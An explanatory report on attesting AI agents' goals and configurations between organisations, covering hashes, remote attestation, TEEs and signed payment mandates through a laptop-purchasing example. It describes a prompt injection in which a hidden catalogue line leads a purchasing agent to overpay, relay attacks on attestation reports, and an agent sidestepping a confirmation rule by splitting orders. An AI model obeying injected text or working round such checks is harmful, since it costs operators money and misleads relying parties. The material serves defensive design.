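# Attesting AI agents' goals and establishing trust between the organisations that run them

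## What a goal state is, and what attestation can show about it

An AI agent is software in which a large language model works through a task in steps. The model proposes a step, ordinary code turns the proposal into an action such as a web search or a payment, and the outcome goes back to the model as input for the next step. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop of planning, acting and observing to distinguish an agent from a single prompt to a language model. They also caution that saying an agent "plans" or "pursues" something describes a pattern in its outputs and does not imply human-like understanding.

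Companies have begun to use such agents to deal with suppliers, customers and partners, whose own agents may answer. A company that runs every agent in a system can inspect or stop any of them. Reid and colleagues point out that once a second company takes part, neither can inspect or stop every agent. The company that receives a request has to judge it by its contents and any evidence sent with it.

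Attestation is signed evidence about a system's state that a remote party can check against expected values. Engineers developed it to show which software a computer had started. An agent's goals are harder to attest, and how much attestation can show about them depends on what counts as part of a goal.

### Alder, Birch and Cedar

Suppose a company called Alder has a purchasing agent buy laptops. The agent may buy up to 200 laptops, at no more than €900 each, from suppliers on an approved list. It may also spend up to €6,000 on freight, so the most it can commit is €186,000. It negotiates with a sales agent run by Birch, a vendor on the list, and books delivery through a freight agent run by Cedar.

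Alder is the operator, the organisation that deploys the agent and whose intent the agent ought to serve. The user is the person who starts the job, such as a procurement officer who types that the sales team needs new machines by March. The operator and user can want different things. For example, the officer may like a brand that Alder's finance department has removed from its list of approved brands. The model provider is the company that trained the language model. If the provider also runs the model on its own servers, Alder never has a copy of the model.

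The relying party is whoever receives a request and must decide whether to act on it. Birch is the relying party when it receives Alder's order, Cedar when it receives the freight booking, and Alder when Birch's agent quotes a price. Birch has a commercial reason to care about the state of Alder's agent. If Alder later repudiates the order because its agent had strayed from its goal, Birch is left with 200 configured laptops and a dispute over who pays.

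### The four parts of a goal state

An agent's goal state is everything that determines what the agent is pursuing at a given moment. It includes the written instructions, which are the system prompt (standing text that the operator places before everything else the model reads), the purchase limits and the officer's request. It also includes the configuration, meaning which model runs and which tools it can call. Configuration is part of the goal state because a different model may act differently on the same instructions, and a tampered-with price-lookup tool can influence a purchase even if the instructions stay the same.

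Another part is the plan and memory that the agent builds up during the task. After an hour of negotiation, Alder's agent might have notes that Birch quoted €870 each for 150 machines and €845 each for 200, that another supplier has no stock before April, and that the next step is to ask Cedar for a date. The last part is the set of tendencies that training left in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. These tendencies include how readily the model accepts a first offer and whether it defers to confident text on a web page. They affect the purchase even though nobody at Alder wrote them down.

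Published designs divide agents differently. *AgentDID* (2026), an identity scheme for agents, separates a static identity (model, tools) from a dynamic state (context, workload, availability). *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) puts identity, memory, code and prompts on one side, and the model, its surrounding software and the host machine on the other, because it concerns agents that outlive any particular model. Both divisions suit their purposes, but neither has a separate category for learned tendencies. That omission matters for questions about goals, because the same notes and instructions may lead to a different purchase with a different model.

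### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Attestation relies mainly on three cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common SHA-256. The same file always produces the same string, but changing €900 to €9,000 in Alder's system prompt produces an unrelated one. Finding a second file with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so comparing two hashes shows whether two files are identical. It doesn't show how they differ, so a harmless rewording fails the comparison just as a malicious edit does.

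A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. Even if Birch has never dealt with Alder's agent, it can check the agent's signature with the key in the agent's certificate. It can then check the certificate with the issuing authority's key, and continue up the chain until it reaches a trust anchor, a public key that Birch already accepts.

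How much of the goal state can Alder capture with these tools?

| Part of the goal state | In Alder's case | What someone can hash | What a matching hash leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | System prompt, limits, officer's request | The text | Whether the text expresses what Alder wants, and whether the model follows it |
| Configuration | Model version, price-lookup tool | Weights file, tool code, settings | How the combination behaves |
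| Plan and memory | Birch's quotes, next steps | A snapshot at one moment | Whether the notes are true, and what they ought to contain |
| Learned tendencies | Readiness to accept a first offer | Only the weights file that holds them | What the tendencies are |

Hashing the plan and memory is easy, but checking the hash is hard because nobody can know in advance the hash of notes on a negotiation that has yet to happen. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, check the changes instead. They hash an agent's whole recorded state (its history, memory, beliefs and commitments, among other things) and require every change to carry a record of who authorised it and what evidence supports it. A verifier reapplies each change and returns a verdict of valid, invalid or indeterminate. The check took a median of 6.21 milliseconds on their default workload.

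In He and Yu's synthetic test set, a simpler checker that looked only at the signed ancestry of each state admitted 80% of the invalid changes, so a signed history is a weak guarantee by itself. The full verifier made no errors, but the labels came from the same policy that it enforces, so the result mainly shows that the code follows its specification. He and Yu also note that authentic records can hold false information. If Birch's agent gives a delivery date that Birch cannot meet, Alder's agent can store that date with valid provenance.

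A model's weights determine its learned tendencies, but a hash of the weights doesn't reveal what those tendencies are. Discovering them takes experiments on the model. If somebody has already tested that exact weights file, a matching hash shows that the test results are for the model now running.

### One attestation, step by step

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) defines a standard vocabulary for remote attestation. It is RFC 9334 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. An attester produces evidence, a set of claims about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence against reference values, the values expected from a system in good order, and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to make its own decision. An endorser, typically the hardware maker,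 vouches that the attester can measure and sign reliably.

Inside the attester, the component that measures must be separate from the component it measures. Otherwise, a compromised agent could falsify its own report to hide the compromise. A trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor, is one common way to separate the two components.

Here is how Birch might use this, with an outside firm as verifier. The sequence follows one of the worked examples in RFC 9334.

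1. Alder's agent sends an order for 200 laptops at €845 each. Birch wants fresh evidence for an order of this size, so it asks the verifier for a nonce, a random number that Alder could not have predicted.
2. The verifier notes the time and sends the nonce to Birch, which passes it on to Alder's server.
3. The measuring component on that server hashes the system prompt and the tool code and records which model is in use. It adds the nonce and signs the bundle.
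4. Birch receives the evidence and forwards it to the verifier without interpreting it.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the help of the hardware maker's endorsement, confirms that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares each hash with its reference value. It then signs an attestation result with a limited lifetime and sends it to Birch.
6. Birch checks the verifier's signature against its own trust anchor and applies its own policy. It accepts the order only if less than, say, sixty seconds have passed since it relayed the nonce.

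Birkholz and colleagues call this arrangement the background-check model, after an employer who telephones a candidate's former employers. Their alternative is the passport model, in which Alder obtains an attestation result and then presents it to Birch, Cedar and anyone else. The passport model avoids repeated appraisals, and Birch never handles the raw evidence, which may reveal a good deal about Alder's systems. However, a reused result goes out of date.

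Even the nonce proves only that the signature came after the verifier issued the number. The signed measurements may date from when the machine started, and the attester's state can change the instant after it signs. RFC 9334 treats this gap as unavoidable and aims only to keep it short enough for the relying party's purposes. Sixty seconds is short enough for a device's firmware, which rarely changes, but may be too long for an agent's plan, which can change with every page the agent reads.

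Attestation has a further weakness when the two sides are different companies. Birch does not know what Alder's system prompt should contain, and Alder probably regards it as confidential, so the reference hash has to come from Alder or from an auditor who has read the prompt on Birch's behalf. If it comes from Alder, a match shows that Alder is running what it registered. This is useful because it exposes any later edit by an intruder or a disgruntled employee, but Birch still does not know how the agent will behave.

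### The objection of 2004

*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) argues that cryptography is "good at certifying entities" but unsuited to certifying behaviour. In the attestation schemes of its day, a hardware module vouched for a computer's lowest layer of software, that layer vouched for the next one up, and so on to the application. Each layer signed a hash of the layer above together with that layer's public key. This told the remote party exactly which program was running. But the party wanted to know whether the program would respect some security policy, and for that it had only the vendor's word.

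They also complained, on practical grounds, that a hash shows nothing about a program's inputs or its state while running, and that software changes constantly. If users may apply any subset of twenty patches to a program, it has over a million legitimate versions, each with its own hash. Operators who reword their agents' prompts every week would create the same problem for whoever keeps the list of approved hashes.

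The term semantic attestation comes from their remedy, which attests to what a system does rather than which exact code it runs. They proposed running the program inside a trusted virtual machine, software like Java's that executes portable code and can monitor it as it runs. The remote party sends the virtual machine a test or a rule, and the virtual machine reports how the program behaves. Any program that passes is acceptable, whoever wrote it.

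They built two prototypes. One monitored a file-sharing program's outgoing messages, checking that a machine announcing itself gave its own network address and that a file offered to others existed on the machine. Five thousand messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds with or without the monitor. The other prototype was for a volunteer project that searches for large prime numbers. The project's server tested the speed and arithmetic accuracy of each volunteer's machine and could then assign work based on the results.

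The prototypes also show that semantic attestation still depends on the older kind, because the remote party has to identify the virtual machine itself by a signed hash. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware available, so their certificate chains began at the operating system. Their method moves trust from every application to one checker, which is a gain if the checker is small and seldom changes.

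The idea only partly applies to agents. A test can determine exactly whether a message contains the right network address or whether an order exceeds €900 per laptop. But the approach also relied on Java's declared types and interfaces, which an analyst can examine before the program runs, and a model's weights have nothing comparable. No one knows how to write "buy what is best for Alder" as a test, either.

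### An agent that passes every check

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, April 2026), a survey that draws on about 80 standards, papers, regulations and industry reports, describes the same gap. It first separates four kinds of identity, because a credential for one is easy to mistake for a credential for another.

- Model identity belongs to the trained artifact, meaning its weights, architecture and training history. A hash of the weights can represent it, and it stays the same until someone retrains the model. Every deployment of those weights shares it.
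- Agent identity belongs to a configured deployment, with its system prompt, persona and tools. Typical artifacts are a hash of the prompt or an agent card, a published description of the agent. It lasts for a session or a task.
- Workload identity picks out one running process, usually by means of a short-lived certificate. Alder could run a thousand copies of its purchasing agent, and this identity shows which copy is on the line.
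- Delegated identity is the authority that a person or organisation has granted, such as Alder's permission to buy laptops. An access token carries it, for as long as the grant lasts.

In practice, a relying party may get none of these in usable form. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% used shared access keys for them. If Alder's agents shared a key, Birch could not tell which of them had placed the order.

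Suppose, though, that Alder has done everything properly. Midway through the task, its agent opens a catalogue page where somebody has hidden a line of text telling purchasing agents that their company has chosen this supplier and that they should collect no further quotes. This is prompt injection, text in the data an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as instructions. The agent orders 200 laptops at €899 each, although another approved supplier offered the same machine at €780, and Alder overpays by €23,800.

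The agent passes all four checks. The model's hash matches because the weights have not changed, the system prompt is word for word what Alder registered, the process holds a valid certificate, and the purchase falls within the grant. The hidden line entered through the agent's working context, the part of the goal state with no reference value, and none of the four credentials covers it.

Otsuka and colleagues describe the underlying mistake as assuming that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. Protected hardware will run an agent whose reasoning an attacker has redirected, because the hardware guarantees only that the loaded code is the code running. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe the same situation on shared scientific computers and call it the hijacked authorized agent. Such an agent needs no stolen password or extra privileges,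 because it already has its user's access.

Measurements in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) support the argument. Checking a hash of the system prompt raised the failure rate of prompt-tampering attacks from 27% to 100%, but prompt injection failed in about half of trials with or without the paper's checks.

Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether cryptography can ever prove an agent's intent or whether human oversight has to take over. For Alder, the answer depends on the part of its intent. The limits on price, quantity and freight are numerical, so a check on the order itself would stop an agent from paying €1,100 a laptop, whether it had been hijacked or was just confused. That check would not have caught the effect of the hidden line, which did its damage within those limits, where Alder had relied on the agent's judgement.

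The survey suggests defining identity as a running comparison between what an agent's operator declares and what others observe the agent doing, rather than as a credential that is either valid or not. A confidence score would fall as the two diverge, but the survey gives no method for computing it. An agent that overpays by 15% on a single purchase, from an approved supplier and within its budget, might barely lower the score.

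## Writing the operator's intent in a form that can be checked

Alder's agent could overpay for laptops without breaking a rule because no rule required it to compare prices. Suppose Alder had also required quotes from three approved suppliers before any order above €10,000. An order placed after only one quote would then have broken a written condition, and a short program could have blocked it.

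Checking whether an agent's conduct matches its operator's intent requires a written record of that intent. Alder needs to finalise this record before the agent starts, because anyone who writes it afterwards can make it fit whatever the agent did.

### Alder's order in three forms

The procurement officer's plain-language version might read:

> Please buy up to 200 laptops for the sales team, at no more than €900 each, from suppliers on our approved list. Get three quotes first. Spend at most €6,000 on freight. We need the machines by March. Check with me before agreeing to anything unusual.

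Any colleague can read and correct this, and it states the purpose. But it leaves open whether €900 includes VAT, whether delivery on 20 March is acceptable, and what counts as unusual. A language model will settle each point somehow, and another model may settle it differently.

A structured specification makes the officer settle most of these points in advance:

| Field | Alder's entry |
|---|---|
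| Goal | Equip the sales team with new laptops |
| Permitted actions | Request quotes, negotiate, order laptops, book freight |
| Forbidden actions | Order from an unapproved supplier; order before three suppliers have quoted |
| Limits | 200 laptops in total; €900 each before VAT; €6,000 freight in total; delivery by 28 February |
| Ask first | Any deposit; any change to the warranty |
| Expiry | 31 January |

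A program can check the limits and the expiry date. It can store the goal but has no way to evaluate it.

The strictest form turns the rules into logical constraints, which are either true or false of any proposed action:

```
laptop order:     supplier is in approved_list
                  AND N + quantity <= 200
                  AND unit_price <= 900
                  AND suppliers_quoted >= 3
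                  AND delivery_date <= 28 February
                  AND today <= 31 January

freight booking:  F + cost <= 6000
                  AND today <= 31 January
```

N is the number of laptops the agent has already ordered, and F is what it has already spent on freight. Without N, two separate orders for 200 laptops would both pass. The checker therefore needs a running total that the agent cannot reset.

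Alder can also check rules written as logical constraints before anyone buys anything. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, can confirm that no permitted series of actions costs more than €186,000 before VAT. It can also find contradictions that would block every order.

However, fewer people can read this version, so a finance manager who would notice a wrong figure in the officer's message might miss it here. This version also leaves out the goal. Alder has good reason to keep all three forms together, using the constraints to decide on each order and the plain text to record what the constraints were for.

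### Signed payment mandates

Payments have the most developed records of this kind. Card payments have long relied on a person's tap or click as evidence of intent, but that evidence is missing when an agent makes the payment. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to replace the tap or click with a mandate, a signed record of what a user has authorised an agent to do.

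AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns a role to each party. Alder's agent is the shopping agent and Birch is the merchant. A credential provider, such as Alder's bank, supplies the means of payment, and a payment processor collects the money for Birch. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the officer the agent's proposed action and collects consent. No language model may run the trusted surface, and all parties must run their checks in ordinary deterministic code. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker.

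Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate fixes the payee, the amount and the payment instrument, and goes to the credential provider, the processor and sometimes the card network. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed checkout, which lists the items and prices, so Birch's agent cannot raise the price afterwards without detection.

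When the officer is present, Birch signs the checkout first, and the officer then reviews that exact purchase and signs both mandates. An absent officer instead signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain constraints in place of a final purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the order of events:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. Each includes the agent's public key, so a thief without the matching private key cannot use them.
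2. The trusted surface displays both to the officer, confirms the officer's identity, for example by fingerprint, and signs them. The officer can now leave.
3. The agent negotiates with Birch, which signs a checkout for 200 laptops at €845 each.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider checks the closed payment mandate against the open one and issues a payment token.
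6. Birch checks the closed checkout mandate against its own cart and against the officer's constraints. Its processor then verifies the payment mandates.
7. Birch and the processor return signed receipts.

If Birch cannot evaluate one of the constraints, it returns an error, and the officer may have to come back to approve the final purchase in person.

The officer can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, in which case Birch trusts the issuer. Alternatively, the company that provides the agent can sign for the officer after obtaining consent through its own trusted surface, in which case Birch has to trust that company directly. AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires such a provider to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent with the key could approve its own limits.

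Birch sees only part of what the officer signed. AP2 uses selective disclosure, in which the signature covers a hash of each item and the agent reveals only the items a recipient needs. Birch can confirm that it is on Alder's approved list without learning which competitors are also on it.

### How well Alder's order fits

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two constraints on the goods, and AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight on the payment. Alder's rules fit them unevenly.

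| Alder's rule | Nearest constraint in AP2 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Approved suppliers only | Allowed merchants, allowed payees | Good |
| Up to 200 laptops | Line items | Quantity is exact, so an order for 150 fails |
| At most €900 each | Amount range | Limits the whole payment, not the unit price |
| At most €6,000 on freight | Amount range | Good, but Cedar needs its own pair of mandates |
| Delivery by 28 February | None | The only date constraint concerns payment |
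| Three quotes first | None | The constraints do not cover how the agent chose |

Fixing the quantity partly makes up for the missing unit price. If Alder sets the order at exactly 200 laptops and caps the payment at €180,000, the average price cannot exceed €900. If the quantity were flexible, the same cap would let the agent buy 150 laptops at €1,200 each. Alder also cannot split one mandate between two suppliers, so it would need two mandates to buy 120 laptops from Birch and 80 elsewhere.

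Mandates can specify a unit price. Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, describes a mandate to buy up to three units of an item at $100 each from a named vendor before a set date. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, checks the mandate and releases the money. Acharya analyses the design's security by argument and reports no measurements.

Anyone can also define a new AP2 constraint by publishing its name, fields and evaluation procedure. A verifier must reject any constraint it does not recognise, which prevents a merchant from ignoring a limit it cannot read. The rule also means that the more precisely Alder writes its mandate, the fewer suppliers can accept it without calling the officer back.

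Another drawback of a unit-price constraint is that Birch, which checks the constraints on the goods, would learn that Alder was willing to pay €900. Birch would learn this only after signing its price of €845, but could use it in the next negotiation. The cap on the total payment is safer because it goes to the credential provider and the processor. But AP2 lets a merchant act as its own processor, and if Birch did so, it would see the cap too.

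### Verifiable Intent and the state of adoption

*Verifiable Intent (VI)*, a companion specification that Mastercard developed with Google and released in March 2026, builds a chain of signed layers. Each layer names the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Who signs | What it holds | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity and device key | About a year |
| 2, user present | User's device | The final purchase and payment | About 15 minutes |
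| 2, user absent | User's device | Constraints and the agent's key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3, user absent | Agent | The final purchase, for the merchant, and the payment, for the network | About 5 minutes |

The third layer has one part that gives the merchant the purchase details and another that gives the card network the payment details. A shared hash links them. In Mastercard's example, a user asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software can enforce the amount and the shop, but descriptive fields such as product name, brand, colour and size are for information only.

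Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body best known for passwordless login standards, says AP2 defines how parties communicate consent and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it. But the two overlap, since both specify signed mandates with constraints.

Google and Mastercard have contributed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the Alliance, where standardisation continues, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The AP2 roadmap limited the first version to purchases made with the user present, so the procedure for absent users is fairly new. Verifiable Intent was still a version 0.1 draft in April 2026.

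The evidence of adoption is mostly plans and endorsements. Fourez (2026) announced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* that Mastercard would build Verifiable Intent into its Agent Pay service within months, and quoted statements of support from Adyen, Fiserv, IBM, Worldpay and others. PayPal has described how it could apply AP2. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which standardises how agents and shops exchange orders, includes AP2 mandates as an extension that applies only if both sides support it.

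EMVCo, the card networks' joint standards body, is also developing a way to share what a consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). McConvey's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (2026) covers an effort to connect the existing protocols. A single standard is unlikely to win, according to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026). Alder may therefore have to express the same order in several formats.

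Payment mandates also leave out much of what a purchasing agent does, such as accepting warranty terms or telling a supplier how many machines Alder will need next year. A draft that an individual submitted to the IETF proposes an "Intent Token" that would tie each agent action, whatever its type, to a signed human authorisation before the agent carries it out.

### Turning instructions into constraints

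In AP2, the shopping agent translates the officer's message into a mandate, so the agent drafts the limits that will later bind it. The specification leaves the method to the agent's developer and sets no standard of accuracy for the translation.

The main safeguard is the officer. AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it thinks it should buy, and the officer must approve this before leaving. The trusted surface guarantees that the officer saw the real mandate rather than the agent's summary, but not that the officer understood it. AP2 identifies acceptable goods by product code, and an officer facing forty codes may well approve them without reading them. If the agent read a malicious web page before drafting the mandate, the attacker could have inserted one of those codes.

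Even careful translators can get the units wrong. AP2 defines the maximum for a payment as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. Alder's cap of €180,000 is 18,000,000 in cents, which software that followed the example would read as €18 million.

Smooth operation is poor evidence that the constraints are right, because a translation that is too loose still lets every legitimate order through, and nobody notices the error until a bad order goes through too. If the translation is too strict, a supplier rejects a legitimate order and the officer hears about it the same day.

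Before signing, Alder can check for loose constraints by running sample orders through them, including some that should fail, such as an order for 201 laptops, a price of €901, a supplier that finance removed last week, or two orders for 150 laptops each. These tests catch only the mistakes that somebody thought of. Alder should count wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected orders separately, because a single accuracy figure could hide the more dangerous kind of error.

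### An order within every limit

Suppose the translation is perfect. The agent collects three quotes and orders 200 laptops from Birch at €640 each, for delivery on 10 February. Every check passes. When the laptops arrive, the sales team discovers that they have Arm processors. The program Alder uses to prepare customer quotations runs only on Intel and AMD processors, so Alder has spent €128,000 on laptops its sales team cannot use.

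Acharya acknowledges that an agent can act in undesirable ways within its permitted scope, and recommends careful mandate design. Here that would mean adding the processor type to the rules, or listing only product codes that somebody has checked for compatibility. But the officer knows hundreds of requirements for a usable laptop and would think to write down perhaps ten, so the next order might arrive with the wrong keyboard layout, or without the port that the office monitors need.

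A rule about procedure can cover requirements that nobody listed. Alder could have the agent buy one laptop, let a salesperson use it for two days, and order the other 199 only after that person signs an approval. This delays the order and may lose Alder a bulk discount, but it tests the laptop against its actual purpose. A similar rule could require approval for any model Alder has never bought before.

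The signed record may weaken Alder's position in a dispute. The mandate protects Alder if its agent exceeds the limits Alder set. But if the agent stayed within those limits and Alder now regrets them, Birch can produce a valid mandate, a matching checkout and a receipt showing that Alder authorised exactly this purchase.

### Vague, changing and conflicting intent

The officer should decide what a vague instruction means, but the agent will decide unless someone asks the officer. If the officer wants laptops "by March", meaning before March begins, the agent may write 31 March into the specification, where it looks as definite as the price limit. The officer can catch the mistake when the agent repeats the order back. Otherwise, nobody will notice it until the laptops arrive late. Alder could have the agent mark every value it inferred, so that the officer knows which lines to read closely.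 AP2 also lets a merchant bring the user back into the transaction when a request does not identify a specific product.

Intent can change while the agent is working. Suppose the sales team shrinks and needs only 140 laptops. Telling the agent does not change the mandate the officer has already signed, which requires exactly 200. If the agent obeys and orders 140, Birch rejects the order, and the officer has to sign a new mandate. If the agent misses the message or is under an attacker's control, it can still order 200, and Birch has no reason to refuse.

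A short lifetime limits this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest that still allows the agent to finish, which for a three-week negotiation is three weeks. Acharya's alternative is a standing policy that a program consults at each payment and that Alder could change at any time. The program must be available for every purchase, and someone must remember to update the policy.

Conditions can also change without anyone revising the order, as when Alder's finance department freezes spending. An individual's draft submitted to the IETF notes that Verifiable Intent's constraints describe the transaction but not the conditions around it, and proposes constraints on those conditions, such as whether the account holds enough money.

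Conflicts arise because several parties can decide what an agent may do. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arrange these parties in layers, with the human user as the source of authority, then the operator, then the agents and tools. They note that a user may request something the operator forbids, and that an operator may provide tools a given user has no right to use. Their ordering suits a consumer spending their own money. At Alder, the officer's authority comes from the company, so the company's rules should prevail when the officer asks for a brand that finance has removed.

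AP2 has no separate role for the user's employer. The officer's signature proves that the officer agreed, but Birch cannot tell whether finance did. Alder can close this gap by running the trusted surface itself and having it check every mandate against company policy before it is signed. The officer could then narrow what finance allows but not widen it. If a mandate named a forbidden brand, the officer would see a refusal on screen before Birch received anything. Without that check, finance would discover the conflict when it reviewed the invoice.

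The model provider's rules are harder to write into the record, because Alder doesn't set them and may not see them in full. Alder can only decide whether to keep using the model. Suppose the provider updates the model so that it asks for human confirmation before any large payment. Alder would notice if the agent stopped to ask, but it might not notice if the agent avoided large orders and bought the laptops in batches of ten, losing the bulk discount while obeying every constraint in the specification.

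## Showing which model, prompt and tools are running

Alder tested its purchasing agent with a particular model, system prompt and set of tools. If someone replaces the model or rewrites the prompt, the officer's signed limits still apply, but the agent may make different choices within them. Alder can detect such a change by measuring the system, which means hashing each component and comparing the result with an approved hash. To convince Birch as well, Alder needs hardware that signs the hashes and that Alder cannot tamper with.

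### What to measure

| Component | What Alder hashes | What a swapped version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The stored weights file | Negotiate badly, or fall for prompt injection more often |
| System prompt | The exact text | Drop the rule about three quotes |
| Tools | The code for looking up prices and placing orders | Show the model false prices |
| Guardrail | The program that checks the agent's proposed actions, with its rules | Let through an order for 300 laptops |
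| Container | The package of system files, libraries and agent code in which the rest runs | Falsify all the other measurements |

Alder has to record the approved hashes before the agent starts. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025), a design for checking AI computations on a blockchain, uses a registry that lists the approved program hashes for each model. A checker then only has to look up the hash it received.

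Both sides must also compute hashes the same way. A large model often comes as several files, and hashing them one by one gives a different result from hashing them joined together. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a signed record of a single run of a model. The record can include which of three hashing methods produced the model's hash, and a verifier must reject any other method.

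### From starting the agent to checking its order

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a trusted execution environment (TEE) lets different parties run a chip, secure it and control the data. Alder could rent a server from a cloud company and rely on the chip maker's protections to keep its prompt secret from the cloud company's staff.

Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. Newer ones, including Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) notes that this removes much of the memory shortage that used to keep AI models out of TEEs.

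For Alder's agent, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Alder gives the container's source code to the outside firm that acts as verifier. The firm reviews the code, builds the container itself, and records its hash along with those of the approved weights, prompt, tools and guardrail.
2. The server loads the container into the TEE. The hardware hashes the container and stores the hash where the container's own code cannot change it.
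3. Code in the container creates a key pair for the agent. The private key never leaves the TEE.
4. The same code loads the weights, prompt, tools and guardrail, and hashes each one before using it.
5. Birch passes on a nonce from the verifier. The container gives the hardware this nonce, the agent's public key and the list of hashes. The hardware adds the container's hash and signs everything with a key that no software can extract.
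6. The verifier traces the signature to the chip maker, compares every hash with its approved value, and sends Birch a signed result that includes the agent's public key.
7. Birch accepts an order only if the matching private key signed it.

The hardware measures only the container. The weights may be many gigabytes and usually arrive after the container has started, so the container's code supplies their hash. The verifier can trust that hash only because it reviewed the code in the first step.

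If the report didn't include the agent's key, Alder could run the approved agent in a TEE on one server and an altered agent on another, then attach the first server's report to the second server's order. Every signature would be valid. Tsyrulnikov calls this a relay attack and recommends the defence described above, which is to create the key inside the TEE and put its public half in the hardware's report. *Session-Bound Agent Identity* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, calls the wider problem context diversion, where each check succeeds on its own but together they authenticate the wrong session, task or agent.

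A timestamp is a weak substitute for the nonce. Tsyrulnikov points out that an Amazon Nitro enclave gets the time from the host machine, so a dishonest host could make an old report look new.

### The report as an Entity Attestation Token

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a standard format for such reports, which the IETF published as RFC 9711. A token is a signed list of named claims, written either as readable text (JSON) or in a compact binary form. The standard has no claims specific to AI. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose some. With them, the main fields for Alder's agent might be:

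| Claim | Entry for Alder's agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_nonce` | The verifier's random number | Standard |
| `iat` | The time of issue | Standard |
| `cnf` | The agent's public key | Standard, from an older web-token format |
| `dbgstat` | Debugging disabled since the machine started | Standard |
| `measurements` | Hashes of the container, system prompt, tools and guardrail | Standard |
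| `ai_model_id` | The model's name and version | Proposed |
| `ai_model_hash` | The hash of the weights, and the hash function used | Proposed |
| `allowed_apis` | The services the agent may call, including Birch's ordering system | Proposed |
| `owner_id` | A pseudonym for Alder | Proposed |
| `ai_sbom_ref` | A link to a list of the agent's software components | Proposed |

The debugging field matters because a debugger could read or change the agent's memory after the hardware has measured it. A token can contain separate sets of claims for different parts of a machine, and each set must include its own part's debugging status. A verifier must not assume that debugging is off in one part just because it is reported as off in another.

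The system prompt has no dedicated claim, even in the proposal by Messous and colleagues, who mention prompts and tools only as possible additions. Alder would have to put the prompt's hash under the general `measurements` claim and tell the verifier how to interpret it.

Birch doesn't need to see the hashes, because the verifier can send it a `measres` claim that reports each comparison as a success, a failure, not run or absent. Withholding the hashes also protects Alder. Tsyrulnikov warns that an outsider can recover short or predictable data from its hash by trying every possibility. If Birch knew the wording of Alder's system prompt apart from the price limit, it could hash the prompt with every price from €700 to €1,200 until one matched. Alder can prevent this by adding a long secret random string to the prompt before hashing it.

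A successful result may cover less than Birch expects. Under RFC 9711, a verifier normally ignores any claim it doesn't recognise, whereas AP2 requires a verifier to reject an unknown payment constraint. RFC 9711 also doesn't specify what a verifier must check. A verifier that doesn't support prompt hashes could therefore approve Alder's token without checking the prompt, so Birch should insist on a separate result for each component.

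The AI claims are unsettled. Messous and colleagues' draft is an individual submission from February 2026 and has no formal standing at the IETF. An earlier draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, proposed claims about what an agent can do, but it has expired. For now, Alder, Birch and the verifier would have to agree among themselves how to define the AI claims.

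### Adding the GPU's report

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory lies outside the main processor's TEE. Some newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have a protected mode and can sign reports about themselves. A verifier needs reports from both the main processor and the GPU, and both should contain the same nonce. Otherwise Alder could pair its server's report with one from a GPU in a different machine.

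Messous and colleagues propose nesting the reports. The outer token describes the platform and contains tokens for the TEE, the agent and each model, which their owners can sign. A lead verifier checks the outer signature and passes each inner token to a specialist verifier that holds the right trust anchor. If any part fails, the lead verifier rejects the whole report unless its policy explicitly allows partial trust.

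Not all existing formats have a field for a GPU's measurements. Tsyrulnikov's company ran its software on a Google server with a protected H100 GPU, but the first version of its receipt has fields for measurements from only two processor platforms. Verifiers must reject unknown fields, so an implementer cannot just add one for the GPU.

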